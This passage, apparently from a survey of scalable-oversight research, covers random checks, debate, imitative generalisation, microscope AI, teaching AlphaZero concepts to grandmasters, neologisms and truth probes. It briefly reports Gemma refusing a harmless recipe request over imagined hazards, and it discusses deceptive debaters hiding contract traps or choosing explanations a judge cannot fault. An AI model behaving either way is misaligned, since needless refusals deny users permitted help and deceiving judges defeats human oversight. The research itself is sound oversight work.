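Random checking works much better when an error affects many of the possible checks. For example, a model might claim to have multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). To test this with Freivalds' check, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed result by it, and compares the two outcomes. If even one number in the claimed result is wrong, the outcomes will differ for at least half of all such lists. Five checks with separate random lists are therefore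 enough to keep the risk of missing an error below 5 per cent, and each takes far less work than multiplying the matrices.

More checks also make a correct answer more likely to fail by accident. An organiser who gets 1 per cent of checks wrong would need 60 passed checks to accept the schedule with 20 requirements. Even if the model always supplied the right records, the method could guarantee only about a 55 per cent chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule. Zhang and colleagues have so far tested the method only in simulations, not with people. In these simulations, one language model questioned another about difficult science and general knowledge questions. Answers that the questioner accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

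There is a strong case that a judge doesn't need interpretability tools for tasks that have good checks. Developers could try to create such checks for more tasks, for example by asking for software with a formal proof that it meets its specification. But the method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, and someone has to know how likely each check is to catch a false claim. In the contract example, a person could check that the dates in different clauses agree, but couldn't write a list of requirements that would settle whether a court will enforce a clause.

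Checks also cover only the properties someone thought to test. A contract could pass every check and still contain a trap the model knew about. To find out whether the model knew, an overseer would need evidence about the model as well as the contract.

### Debates with interpretability readouts

No published debate experiment appears to have given judges readouts of the debaters' activations. All the judges described above worked from arguments, quotes and the text of the problem. So there is no direct evidence on whether readouts would make judges more accurate, or whether judges would trust them too much.

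In one part of their study, Carro and colleagues created biased judges by changing the judges' activations. They identified patterns of activity associated with a true or false belief about a topic and used them to push the judges, three small open models, towards one belief or the other before the debate. This did not give any judge information about what a debater knew.

One result from Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study gives a reason to try the experiment. They trained Bob separately on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the correct answers. When his task was to say whether each solution was right, he learned to do so accurately. When his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from. So a model can be able to tell right answers from wrong ones and still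 have trouble convincing a judge in words. A readout of Bob's own assessment might avoid the need for persuasion. But Bob learned to make those assessments from the correct answers, which would not be available in the cases where people most need help, and the judge would still have to decide whether to trust the readout.

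## Imitative generalisation: searching for knowledge in a form people can read

Debate works badly for knowledge that comes from many examples and has no short justification. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about how to tackle a physics problem. One says that arguments from conservation of energy have usually worked on such problems, the other says that arguments from forces have worked better, and neither has a proof. The first debater could claim that energy did better in each half of the problems they learned from, and the second could challenge one of the halves, as Bob did with the primes. But they would have to go back through the training data whenever either appealed to experience.

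Imitative generalisation is a proposal to go through the data once and store its lessons in a form that people can read, so that judges and debaters can look them up. Christiano (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning the prior*, and Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. She describes it as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, because it leaves several serious questions open.

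### How the search works

Christiano introduces the scheme with a forecasting example. Let D be a set of past questions with known answers, and D′ a set of new questions about the coming years. If D is small, a person can study it and then answer the questions in D′. If D′ is large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn from their answers to answer the rest. But nobody has time to read a D with billions of entries. Christiano proposes having a computer search for background material, z, that would let a person who has never seen D answer as if they had studied it. At its simplest, z is a few pages of facts, rules of thumb and estimates.

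The search looks for the z with the highest score:

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every question x and known answer y in D. The prior is how plausible a person finds z before looking at the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person would give to the answer y if they took z to be true. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so by Bayes' rule the winner is the z that this person would find most probable after studying all of D. The person never has to study it, because each judgement about the data concerns only one question.

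Even so, the search needs far more judgements than people could supply. Researchers would train one model to predict how plausible people find a given z, and another to predict the answers people would give using it. As the search reached new candidates, people would judge some of them to keep both models accurate. Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask people for probabilities, so she would show them two candidates and ask which is more plausible. After the search, people would answer a sample of questions from D′ using the winning z, and a third model would learn to imitate them.

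An ordinary network would learn from D and then answer the questions in D′ directly. Its answers to unfamiliar questions would depend on whatever patterns its design and training happened to favour, and it might learn only to answer as a person would. In imitative generalisation, people decide how what was learned from D applies to D′, and the models only imitate people on questions from the same pool as their training questions.

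In the discussion of his post, Christiano argued that training does not reward the model predicting people's answers for storing knowledge itself and leaving z empty. It rewards the model only for matching what a person with z would say, even if a different answer is right. The knowledge therefore has to go into z, where it can change the person's mind.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N new questions from the same pool, with a 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no such answer during training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees good answers only on average and that developers would need another method for rare failures. He still thought the scheme was progress,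 because without z people would not know which answers were bad.

### Huskies on grass

Barnes explains the scheme with photos of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photos, some are on grass. The people labelling the new photos know what dogs are but cannot identify the breeds, and they have no guidebook. A network trained in the usual way might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it is any picture with a lot of white pixels in the bottom half. Both rules fit the labelled photos, so the training does not particularly favour the first.

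Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling dogs. Suppose, for illustration, that people give the known labels a total log probability of −10 whether they follow the wolf-like dog rule or the white pixels rule. They find the first rule much more plausible, because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground it stands on. Say they give the two rules log priors of −5 and −15. The scores are then −15 and −25. With natural logarithms, a gap of 10 makes the first rule about 22,000 times as probable as the second. A person who follows the first rule will correctly label a husky on grass.

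The labellers contributed no knowledge of huskies, only a sense of what kind of rule to expect. That sense is likely to be weaker for subjects such as protein folding, where most people have no idea what a plausible rule looks like. Barnes also admits that nobody needs the scheme for dogs, because an employer would give the labellers a guidebook or let them look through the labelled photos and take notes. The scheme is for cases where the relationship is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

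The prior counts once in the score, while the fit to the data counts once for every photo. This usually helps, because a few labelled huskies on grass would count heavily against the white-pixel rule, whatever people thought of it beforehand. But it also creates a difficulty, which Barnes described to AXRP. One possible z is an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. People who followed it would label the photos in D very well but still have no idea whether to trust the network on new ones.

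Suppose that copying the network leads people to give each correct label a probability of 99 per cent, and that the best readable instructions lead them to give it 90 per cent. Copying the network then scores about 0.095 points more on each photo. After 1,000 photos it is about 95 points ahead, and the readable instructions can win only if people find them more plausible by a factor of about e⁹⁵, a 42-digit number. With a million photos, no realistic prior could make up the difference, so readable instructions have to predict almost as well as the network does. Barnes hoped to find a way of representing knowledge in which any structure that could be shown to people would beat "just trust this big black box". She thought this might be achievable but was confused about how to do it.

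### Text or an annotated network

A text can hold facts, rules and numbers, and can express uncertainty. Christiano suggests that z might give a range for how many people each infected person goes on to infect. For serious use, z would have to be the size of a library, and no judge could read it all. He would have two models debate what to predict about a question, assuming everything in z is true, and quote the few passages that matter. In the contract example, z might record how often courts have refused to enforce each of several thousand kinds of clause, and Bob could quote the entry that covers clause 412. The judge would then have a passage to check, as judges did in the debates about science fiction stories.

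Finding the right text is difficult. Developers train networks with gradients, which show how a small change to each of the network's weights (its internal numbers) would affect the score. Words do not change by small amounts, so a search over text has no gradient to follow. Barnes suggests asking people to propose descriptions, then training a model to imitate how they do it, so that the search can try many more candidates that make sense.

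A false statement in z lowers its score if it leads people to predict wrong answers in D, or if people find it implausible. A false but plausible statement about something that never comes up in D would not lower the score. That matters because z is meant to help people with questions unlike those in D.

Barnes regards the limits of language as the biggest problem with text. People may learn even a dog breed more easily from pictures than from a description. Adding diagrams to z would help there, since people are good at interpreting images, but it is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold. She told AXRP that a text containing everything AlphaFold knows would be hopelessly inefficient to search for, and that its readers would not understand it at all.

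Her alternative is to let z be a neural network with written notes on its parts. The notes might identify neuron 327 as a dog ear detector and the final neuron as the husky detector. A person runs the network on a photo, sees which annotated parts are active, and uses that to choose a label. The notes don't have to explain everything. Barnes gives the example of a blind person doing the labelling. If z were text, it would have to take this person through calculations on individual pixels to find the edges in the picture. With annotated detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the same person could leave those calculations to the network and reason about the dog.

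This form should also be easier to optimise, because most of the knowledge is in the weights and researchers can start from a network that already recognises features of dogs. They then adjust the weights and the notes together, using the same score as before. People now judge how plausible the network and its notes are in combination.

The score is supposed to expose wrong notes in two ways, through the fit to the data and through the prior. If a note describes a part as distinguishing pointy ears from floppy ones, when it actually distinguishes boats from aeroplanes, people who rely on the note will mislabel dogs and the fit will suffer. A subtler error is to describe a snow detector as a husky detector. This causes no mistakes on the labelled photos, where huskies and snow always appear together, so Barnes relies on the prior to catch it. Someone who traced the connections would see that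 the supposed husky detector received no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or coats, and would find that suspicious.

The second check depends on the other notes being right. If the snow detector were labelled "thick grey fur", its connection to the husky detector would look reasonable. Only photos showing one without the other, such as a grey, fluffy dog of another breed on grass, would reveal the error. Barnes says the tricky part is matching the notes to what the network detects, and says only that optimising for a high prior will "hopefully" force the notes to make sense. Researchers would therefore still need causal tests to establish that the notes are faithful to the network.

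### Microscope AI

Olah's microscope AI takes these steps in the opposite order. Developers first train a network normally, then use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned, and people act on that knowledge themselves. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* uses Google Translate to illustrate the difference. Translate gives users translations, while a microscope version would give them access to all the knowledge of languages that the network had learned.

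Barnes sees two safety benefits. Nobody has to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect each piece of knowledge before they use it, which gives them a chance to notice concepts that are likely to fail on new cases. Imitative generalisation has similar aims, but it searches directly among readable representations instead of hoping to read a finished network. Both methods work only if what a given network knows can be put in a form people could understand.

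Olah was unusually confident that a network's knowledge can be put in a form people can read. He compared finding that form to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The result might be enormous, as long as the Linux kernel, but he expected it to be faithful to the network and understandable with enough effort. Much other interpretability research aims only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

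A little practical evidence supports him. His team at OpenAI built a website, also called Microscope, with several kinds of visualisation for every significant neuron in a set of image networks. Barnes reports that using it taught the team a lot about telling dog breeds apart. This shows that people can learn something from a network, at least in a subject where they can look at pictures, though it doesn't show how much they missed.

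The order of the steps also affects what can go wrong. In Microscope AI, nothing in training pushes the network to be readable, so it may develop the alien concepts that Olah expected in networks beyond human ability. Imitative generalisation does push for readability, but it relies on people's judgements of plausibility, so a search that is good at raising the score may find notes that people like but that are false. Microscope AI avoids that pressure as long as developers do not train the network against their interpretability tools.

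Both methods may also lose out to less cautious ones. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and was more hopeful about using interpretability to audit models. He thought developers might still be able to rely on microscopes for some time if the leading group was well ahead of its rivals.

### How large a useful z would have to be

Christiano at first imagined a z much bigger than any neural network. Nobody would write it out in full, but a second model would produce whichever part a reader asked for, and people would work through z with the help of debate or other AI assistance. He later became less optimistic about this idea.

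His reason was that a network's weights are already a condensed version of D, so a z that lets people match the network needs to hold about as much information as the weights. He expected it to be about the same size. But if z must also capture what the network learned, Christiano said, then it "has to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". In that case the scheme may only restate the original problem, that people cannot read the weights. He decided to start with an easier version, in which the reader has plenty of time to study a z of that size, and to leave the case of limited time for later.

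Christiano and colleagues returned to imitative generalisation in their 2021 report on latent knowledge and found a further difficulty, which they call ontology mismatch. The concepts that best predict the camera footage may not correspond to the concepts people use. A person could then follow z well enough to calculate what the camera would show, and still not know which part of the calculation meant that the diamond was in the vault.

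### Judging the plausibility of a whole library

The score requires a single number for the plausibility of z as a whole. People can say how likely they find one statement about huskies, but a useful z might contain millions of statements. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, examined this problem in *Learning the smooth prior*, a set of notes he wrote in January 2021 and Hubinger published with comments the following year. Irving treats z as a network that generates statements on request, since nobody expects it to be written out in full.

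He gives four statements that describe a husky as a big or large fluffy dog, similar or closely related to a wolf, and a fifth that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four husky statements are almost paraphrases, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.81. Treating all five as independent would give 0.59, and the same mistake would give a thousand paraphrases of one well-founded belief a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A dishonest debater could use this to discredit a good z by choosing statements that looked independent but were not.

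A judge can't sort the statements into clearly separate groups and count each group once, because a generative network can produce a series of sentences whose subject changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes.

Rohin Shah suggested in reply that debaters could settle the matter by dividing z. Suppose Alice says that the probability of z is 10⁻³⁰, made up of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. Bob agrees about the first half but says that the second is 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They keep dividing the second half until they disagree about a single sentence. Irving objected that this seems to assume that people can work out the probability of all of z from judgements about one or two statements at a time. Shah replied that the judge must decide how probable the disputed sentence is given everything else in z, which a person cannot do immediately, so the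 debate would have to continue. Asking people to compare two versions of z, as Barnes proposes, raises the same question. If the only difference is that one version has an extra sentence, the ratio of their probabilities is the probability of that sentence given the rest.

Shah thought that the debaters could quote the relevant parts of z, as they would with any large source, and that if this failed, ordinary debate would have problems too. Irving didn't accept the comparison, because people may be able to judge debates on many questions but not on this one. Neither of them could describe what a transcript would look like, which Irving took as some evidence that a workable procedure might not exist.

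Irving hoped that, similarly, the probabilities of small groups of statements would be enough to work out the probability of the whole. Taken literally, this is false. Suppose we toss two fair coins and the statements are "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two match". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4. If we replace the third statement with "the two differ", every pair still has probability 1/4, but the three can never all be true. A judge who knew only the probabilities of pairs therefore could not tell a believable z from an impossible one.

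An assumption of this kind may still be close enough to the truth to be useful. Shah worried that more intelligent debaters would find more of the cases where it fails. Irving thought a safety margin might deal with these cases, and compared it to computer arithmetic. Computers round numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the rounding error stays within a fixed limit, so no one, however intelligent, can find inputs that exceed it. To set such a margin for z, researchers would first have to understand how the assumption fails. Irving also acknowledged that the whole scheme might not work.

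Irving did find one thing that imitative generalisation might add to debate. In an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, which Irving takes as given, economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. An AI could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another, and no judge would see the contradiction. If both recommendations had to follow from the same z, a search for inconsistencies could find it. Hubinger proposed getting some of this benefit within debate by letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question. He added that this fails when an inconsistency is spread over too many statements to show to a person.

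### Prospects for an experiment

Christiano, Barnes and Irving report no experiments with the scheme. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that she thought the direction was right but had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. She suggested more interpretability research to anyone who wanted to help, because finding a form of z that people can understand is close to the problem Olah's team was already working on.

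Researchers could run a small test of usability with something like the husky photos. They could plant a misleading cue in the labelled pictures, search for a z, and see whether people label new pictures more accurately with z than without it. They could also get a rough measure of coverage by comparing those people with an ordinary network on further pictures like the labelled ones, because any knowledge missing from z should show up as a difference in accuracy. However, a test with dogs would reveal little about subjects in which the network's concepts are new to everyone. To study those, it helps to start with a network already stronger than any human expert, as researchers did when they taught chess grandmasters some of a machine's concepts.

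## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Some of what it learned was already familiar to players. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts missing from human games, then tested whether some of the world's best players could learn them.

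### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. A neural network takes the position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies. The search produces one top-rated line of play and many lower-rated ones.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Schut and colleagues search for each concept separately, while some other methods learn a large dictionary of directions all at once.

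The researchers wanted concepts that explain plans, so they compared activations along the preferred line with activations along worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activation at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move j. The search looks for the direction v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j.

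Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, which fits the idea that a concept contains nothing irrelevant. As written, the formula has a useless solution in which every weight is zero, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) in the worse one, and the preferred line must score at least 1 higher. A weight of 0.25 on the second number is enough, since 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1. Using the third number instead would take a weight of −0.5, so the search picks the second, which needs a smaller weight. In one of the layers the researchers studied, a real activation has 16,384 numbers, and a single direction has to satisfy many such comparisons at once.

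A good plan may also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reversed the inequality for those cases. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games from a wide range of openings. They kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, and both were stronger than the best human players.

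They also tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) reports that directions for standard strategic themes satisfied the inequalities in at least 90 per cent of unseen cases. Strengthening such a direction in AlphaZero could also make it solve more puzzles on that theme. This is causal evidence that AlphaZero uses the directions, but because the themes were already known, it supports the method more than any particular new concept.

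### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to another network. They first collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from worse ones. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the test prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

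A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. The first student therefore learned something from the prototypes that it would not have learned from just any lesson by a stronger player. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played those positions as well as AlphaZero had after tens or hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training. The teachability test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

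The next test was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions of each set. With uᴴ for the human directions and uᴬ for AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

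min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢuᴴᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢuᴬᵢ‖²,

where each sum runs from 1 to k. The score is positive when AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction, and a concept passed only if this held for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both tests.

Calling a concept "new" therefore means only that AlphaZero's games express it better than grandmasters' games do, as measured inside AlphaZero's own network. Players might still understand an idea that they rarely get to use. The grandmasters described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural", which is useful additional evidence of novelty.

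### A bishop that takes two moves

In one prototype, White has to decide where to put a bishop on move nine. A grandmaster in the study chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, although White appears to waste a move.

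In one continuation, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight to g4, opening a bishop's line of attack on the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points of material for six by the usual count, and wins nothing back immediately. AlphaZero still evaluates White's position as better. The same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn has not moved to h6.

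In another, quite different prototype of the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but admit it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero.

Schut and colleagues tried to narrow down the meaning of new concepts by linking them to known ones that tend to occur in the same positions. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The concept in the bishop example was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the full network contained 29 per cent of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept is only a weak clue to what a new one means.

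### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted one set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted a new set on the same concepts. Each test usually had four puzzles per concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

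| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. All four improved, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to get better or worse.

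Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be very strong evidence of improvement. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total of 11 more puzzles solved. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

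The experiment with grandmasters also had no control group. Schut acknowledges in her thesis that it did not measure improvement on concepts the players had not studied. The players may have learned to look for the kind of move a chess engine would choose, without learning any particular concept. She doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work extensively with engines, and points out that such general learning would still be useful. The experiment with network students did include a control. For the grandmasters, a second group could have studied the same number of random AlphaZero positions before taking the same final test.

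Some players who chose the wrong move in the final test may still have learned the concept, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments before choosing another. In other cases, the player did not seem to have learned it. One grandmaster solved a puzzle about giving up a pawn for space, but in the final test rejected the correct pawn advance because Black could reply with a rook move that held on to extra material. AlphaZero had analysed the same reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed after it.

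The study therefore provides some evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's play, and weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts found in its network. The players saw positions and moves, but not the activations used to group the positions. Nobody has tested whether that grouping helps people more than a random selection would.

### From the chessboard to a disputed contract

The grandmasters had to work out each idea from a handful of examples, without a definition, which makes the study relevant to knowledge that has no short justification. In the contract case, Bob may expect a clause to fail because of a pattern across thousands of lawsuits. He could show the judge a few dozen similar clauses with the courts' decisions, then ask the judge to predict the decisions on others. If the judge's predictions on those unseen cases improve, the pattern is probably real, even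 if neither Bob nor the judge can put it into words.

But the researchers chose the chess positions by a fixed rule, and AlphaZero was not rewarded for misleading anyone. A debater would choose the lawsuits that helped it win. The judge would need test cases chosen by the opponent or at random, and enough of them to notice if the lesson had left out the exceptions.

The test cases would also need reliable answers. Matching AlphaZero's move is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person and players can test a line on the board. If judges of contracts were scored on agreement with the model, one who trusted it completely would get a perfect score whether or not the model was right. Court rulings are a better standard for litigated clauses, though a ruling may depend on facts outside the contract. Some scientific claims can also be checked independently of the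 model. For example, a laboratory can measure whether a new protein binds to its target. Other claims could take decades to test, so the judge would have to rely on a pattern learned from questions that people have already settled.

The grandmasters' expertise may be even harder to replace. Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could go beyond it, and even these players missed more than half of the final puzzles. The equivalent judge of a contract would be a leading commercial lawyer with time to study. In most debate experiments, the judges had no special knowledge of the subject. Learners with less expertise than the grandmasters might need a different kind of teaching.

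A judge may also need to know whether the model relied on a concept in the case at hand. Schut argues that for giving people new insights, a concept's usefulness can matter more than strict faithfulness to the network. That is reasonable for a chess player, who benefits from any idea that wins games. But a lawyer could learn a sound rule from a model's examples without knowing whether the model used it to draft clause 412.

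The researchers also tested only about a tenth of the concepts they had found with people, and they had searched only two layers for concepts that fit a single direction. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, much as Olah expected in systems beyond human ability. The drop could also mean that later layers combine simple concepts or discard details they no longer need, which is how Schut explains a smaller drop in part of AlphaZero. Either way, a judge who looks only for familiar concepts may miss much of what determines the move.

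### New words for a machine's concepts

In chess, the researchers could show positions instead of describing concepts in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating new words for machine concepts. People could then combine a new word with ordinary ones and discuss the concept without explaining it each time. A new word also discourages people from assuming that they already understand the concept. Researchers who call part of a network a "sentiment neuron" may forget that what it detects probably differs from the human concept of sentiment.

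Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. A model receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers put the new word into prompts, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust only that word's embedding until the model tends to give the preferred responses. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves as before on prompts without the new word.

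Two of the three experiments taught a human concept to the machine. One trained a new word for variety and tested it in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9. Without it, the language model Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

The third experiment went in the direction a judge would need. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, intending it to mean "good" by Gemma's own standards. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense. It refused to write one that was extremely *not* good, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. This revealed that Gemma tends to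 give refusals low scores. But the average scores for the two kinds of request were close, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and no human learners took part.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in existing words may be able to replace a new word, but they compare this to describing a house every time you want to mention one. They also say that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request that changes the model's behaviour.

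In a later test, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) asked models to explain their new words. One model described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting them into a prompt and measuring whether they produced the same behaviour as the word itself. This causal test can expose a description that sounds plausible but has no effect.

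A description can pass this test and still be useless to a person. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts the example of a model that learned a word for single-sentence answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" made its responses much shorter, although no English speaker would guess why. If descriptions are meant for a human judge, researchers would also have to test them on people, such as by asking them to predict the model's behaviour from the description.

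### Models that teach

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask it questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to models that can talk. In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in a conversation, keeps track of what the user understands, and uses this to help the user understand the model.

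Their hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It would then introduce a concept under a new name, "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. A player who rejected a pawn advance because of a rook move could ask the model why the rook move fails.

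Kim and colleagues present no experiment and expect one to be difficult, because the learner's replies are part of the method. Two people with the same question may have entirely different conversations, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. They suggest using language models in place of some learners, while still measuring whether real users do better at a task.

There is some indirect evidence that a model can teach interactively. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that pupils did better on the first question of the next topic after tutoring by LearnLM than after tutoring by humans alone. The lessons covered ordinary school material, so the trial did not test whether a model can teach people something that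 no human already knows.

In a debate, the model teaching the judge may also be arguing for the wrong verdict. If it tracks what the judge understands, it could use that information to choose the explanation the judge is least able to fault. Kim and colleagues warn that their approach depends on the model's cooperation and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. They suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, so that its answers would have to stay consistent with what the researchers observe. They think methods that examine the network directly may work better for high-stakes uses such as checking for deception.

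## Truth probes: a number for whether the model believes a claim

A truth probe is the simplest way to examine a network directly. It takes the model's activation on a claim and returns one number meant to show whether the model believes the claim. In the contract debate, a judge could apply a probe to Alice's statement that clause 412 is harmless, even without Alice's cooperation.

### Training and reading a linear probe

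Most truth probes are linear. Researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". They run each one through the model and record the activation at one layer, often at the last word. The probe turns an activation φ into a score

p = σ(θ · φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here θ is a direction, a list of weights like those for the chess concepts in AlphaZero, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the weighted total plus b into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, (2, −1, 1), and the weights were (1, 0.5, −0.5) with b = 0, the total would be 1 and the score 0.73. Training adjusts θ and b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, while the language model stays the same.

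Researchers choose a threshold to turn a probe's scores into verdicts. A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more lies. Many studies avoid the choice by reporting AUROC, the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random pair of one honest and one dishonest example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

People can only label claims they can check. On harder claims, a probe trained on their labels might track what people would believe instead of what the model believes. This is again the problem of getting a human simulator instead of a direct translator.

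### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one.

The researchers start with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They record the model's activation on each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimises the average, over all the questions, of

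L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The part in square brackets is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, and the part with the minimum penalises this.

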